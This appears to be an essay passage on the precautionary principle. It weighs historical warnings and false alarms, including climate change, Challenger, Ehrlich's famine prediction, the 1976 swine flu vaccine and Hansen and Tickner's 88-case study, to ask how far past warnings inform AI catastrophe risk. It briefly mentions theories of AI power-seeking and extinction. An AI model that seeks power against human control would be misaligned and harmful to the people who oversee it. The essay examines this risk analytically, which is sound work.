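Svante Arrhenius calculated his 1896 estimate from physics, and nobody could yet check it against observed warming. It was hardly a warning, since he expected a warmer climate to be pleasant. Planned Obsolescence dates the scientific consensus to the 1970s, about 80 years later, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990.

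The evidence for climate change became much stronger over time. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to *The California Report*. In public, the industry emphasised the uncertainty. In 1980 the institute published an optimistic booklet about fossil fuels, six months after an engineer told its task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". As late as 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

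The strict standard of evidence therefore did less harm than the 94 years between Arrhenius and the 1990 report suggest. The world burned little fossil fuel in 1896 by later standards, and a government that acted then would have relied on one untested calculation. The harmful delay began around the 1970s, when the evidence was good and emissions were high.

For the cost, *The California Report* cites the Stern Review, a study for the British government. The review estimated that failing to address climate change could cost 5% to 20% of economic output each year, while cutting emissions would cost about 1%. Those figures compare action with inaction, so they do not show what a delay of 20 or 90 years cost. They also come from models, so someone who refuses to count model-based estimates can't use them to show that waiting was a mistake.

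### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The shuttle fleet had made 24 earlier flights, nine of them by Challenger, without losing a crew. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

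The 24 successful flights did little to settle that disagreement. A run of 24 safe flights had a 79% chance if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were right. The record therefore favoured the managers by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, and Challenger's own nine flights by about 1.1. The same arithmetic applies to a run of AI releases without a disaster.

Some space shuttle flights before the 1986 Challenger disaster were near misses, in which hot gas damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather. They had few measurements to support this advice, and managers judged the evidence inconclusive. It would have been too weak to justify ending the shuttle programme, but a delay of a day or two would have done very little harm compared with losing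 a crew.

### The famine that did not come

In the late 1960s several American writers predicted mass starvation. William and Paul Paddock published *Famine 1975!* in 1967, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed many people in that decade, but nowhere near hundreds of millions.

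Paul Ehrlich predicted mass famine by extending the trend in population and assuming that farmers could not keep up. But India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, as farmers planted new high-yielding varieties. A correct warning can look false afterwards because people acted on it in time. This is a weak defence of Ehrlich's prediction, because the new wheat was already spreading when his book *The Population Bomb* came out in 1968, and he had said that no emergency programme could prevent the deaths.

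The Paddocks wanted the United States to stop sending food to countries they thought nobody could save, including India. Their prediction of famine was wrong, but the government might have caused a famine if it had followed their advice.

### The 1976 flu vaccine

In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, describes the conflicting evidence about the danger. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and scientists had never seen a new strain appear without a major epidemic. Two theories about the timing of epidemics also seemed to predict one. But a British experiment with six volunteers and an American one with monkeys suggested that the virus caused only mild illness.

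In 1976, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme in December. By then they knew of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves, six of them fatal. The syndrome was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others.

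Hansen and Tickner think that even in hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong. The rule for when to act supports them, at least financially. The programme's budget was $135 million, and the 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of a similar loss, the programme was worth its budget as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%.

But one government adviser suggested a safer option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared. Other officials thought distribution would take too long, and they had some reason to, because in the 1957 pandemic doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began. The advisory committee never properly discussed the idea. Storing the vaccine would still have cost most of the money, but it would have harmed nobody unless the epidemic arrived.

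### The study of 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner's study is a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). An earlier volume, from 2001, covered only warnings that governments wrongly ignored. Its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched publications for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts from universities, industry and campaign groups. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them in a few books. They agreed that a case was a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and scientists now had at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

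| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody had regulated the activity | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
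| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms were a 1977 warning label on the sweetener saccharin, a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, and American regulators' reluctance to approve irradiated food. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms were "few and far between" compared with neglected warnings.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised the criteria used in an earlier version of the study, arguing that it labelled many uncertain risks "real" without any demonstrated harm. For instance, it treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper limits as if they were true values. Cox thought this might explain why the researchers had found so few false alarms.

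In an article published by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance objected to counting an alarm as false only if a government had regulated. It gave the MMR scare as an example, although it mistakenly said that the study had called the science unsettled. The objection is a good one, because a false warning can do harm without any regulation. A 1998 paper about 12 children led many British parents to refuse the vaccine. An estimate of how often warnings are wrong should include the MMR scare.

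The unsettled cases affect the share of false alarms even more. Without the 24 cases that Hansen and Tickner excluded for other reasons, 64 remain, of which 32 are unsettled. The share of false alarms among the 64 is 6% if all the unsettled risks are real and 56% if none is. Some of these risks have since become clearer. For example, a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

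Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could check. Their result counts against the books they drew on, which presented many real or unsettled risks as imaginary, but it does not show how often early warnings in general are right.

### Why lists of cases cannot settle the matter

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* reports that contributors to the 2001 volume had to say when the first credible scientific warning came. Someone who works backwards from a known disaster will usually find a warning about it, but won't find the equally credible warnings about disasters that never happened.

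Suppose scientists issue 1,000 early warnings and 50 are correct. Historians write about 40 of the correct ones, because disasters followed, and about 10 of the 950 wrong ones. Four-fifths of the warnings in the history books are then correct, but only one in 20 was correct among all the warnings people had to decide whether to act on. Books about health scares have the opposite bias, because the people who write them look for alarms they believe were false.

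Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess which of three similar quotations is about AI. The other two are the 1965 testimony on tobacco and Singer's 1990 remark on climate. The similarity shows that an industry can exploit a call for more evidence, but it is very weak evidence that the people now calling for more evidence about AI are wrong. People who doubted the famine predictions or the flu programme could have used the same words and been right. The tobacco companies, unlike those doubters, had confirmed the harm themselves and hidden it.

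*The California Report* also warns against assuming that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives. Some commenters on a draft said that AI companies disclose more about safety, and that most of the report's cases were policy successes.

Tobacco and climate also differ from AI catastrophe because researchers had counted smokers' deaths before Congress required a warning label, and had measured rising temperatures before governments agreed to limit emissions. A warning about human extinction is closer to Arrhenius's calculation or Ehrlich's prediction, because nobody has observed the harm. Some warnings of this type have been right. In 1974 two chemists calculated that gases used in spray cans would destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most such uses in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But unlike theories of AI power-seeking, that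 warning relied on chemistry that scientists could test in a laboratory.

### What a fair sample would need

Better history could still help. The National Academies describe a 1978 analysis by the economist Talbot Page, who argued that a decision about an uncertain hazard needs four numbers: the cost of a false alarm, the cost of a missed danger, and the probability of each. Collections of cases give examples of the costs but can't supply the probabilities. For those, researchers would have to:

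- gather every warning of a certain kind from the newspapers, journals and hearings of a chosen period, before looking up what happened
- record how good the evidence was when each warning appeared
- note whether anyone acted on it in time
- have people who do not know the strength of the original evidence judge the outcomes, and report unsettled cases separately

They could then measure how much more often warnings with rigorous evidence were right than warnings with only arguments or rough models.

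Nobody seems to have built a systematic sample of past warnings about global catastrophe. The closest attempt may be Allan Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), which evaluates fears about the health risks of technology from 1948 to 1971. Choosing a fixed period reduces the temptation to pick famous disasters. But warnings about health risks, such as those from food additives, are a poor guide to warnings about the end of humanity.

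Even a complete sample of past warnings would contain only failed predictions of human extinction, because if one had come true, nobody would be left to count it. Warnings of wars, epidemics and famines that could have killed millions would be more informative, because people survive such disasters and can record which warnings were right.
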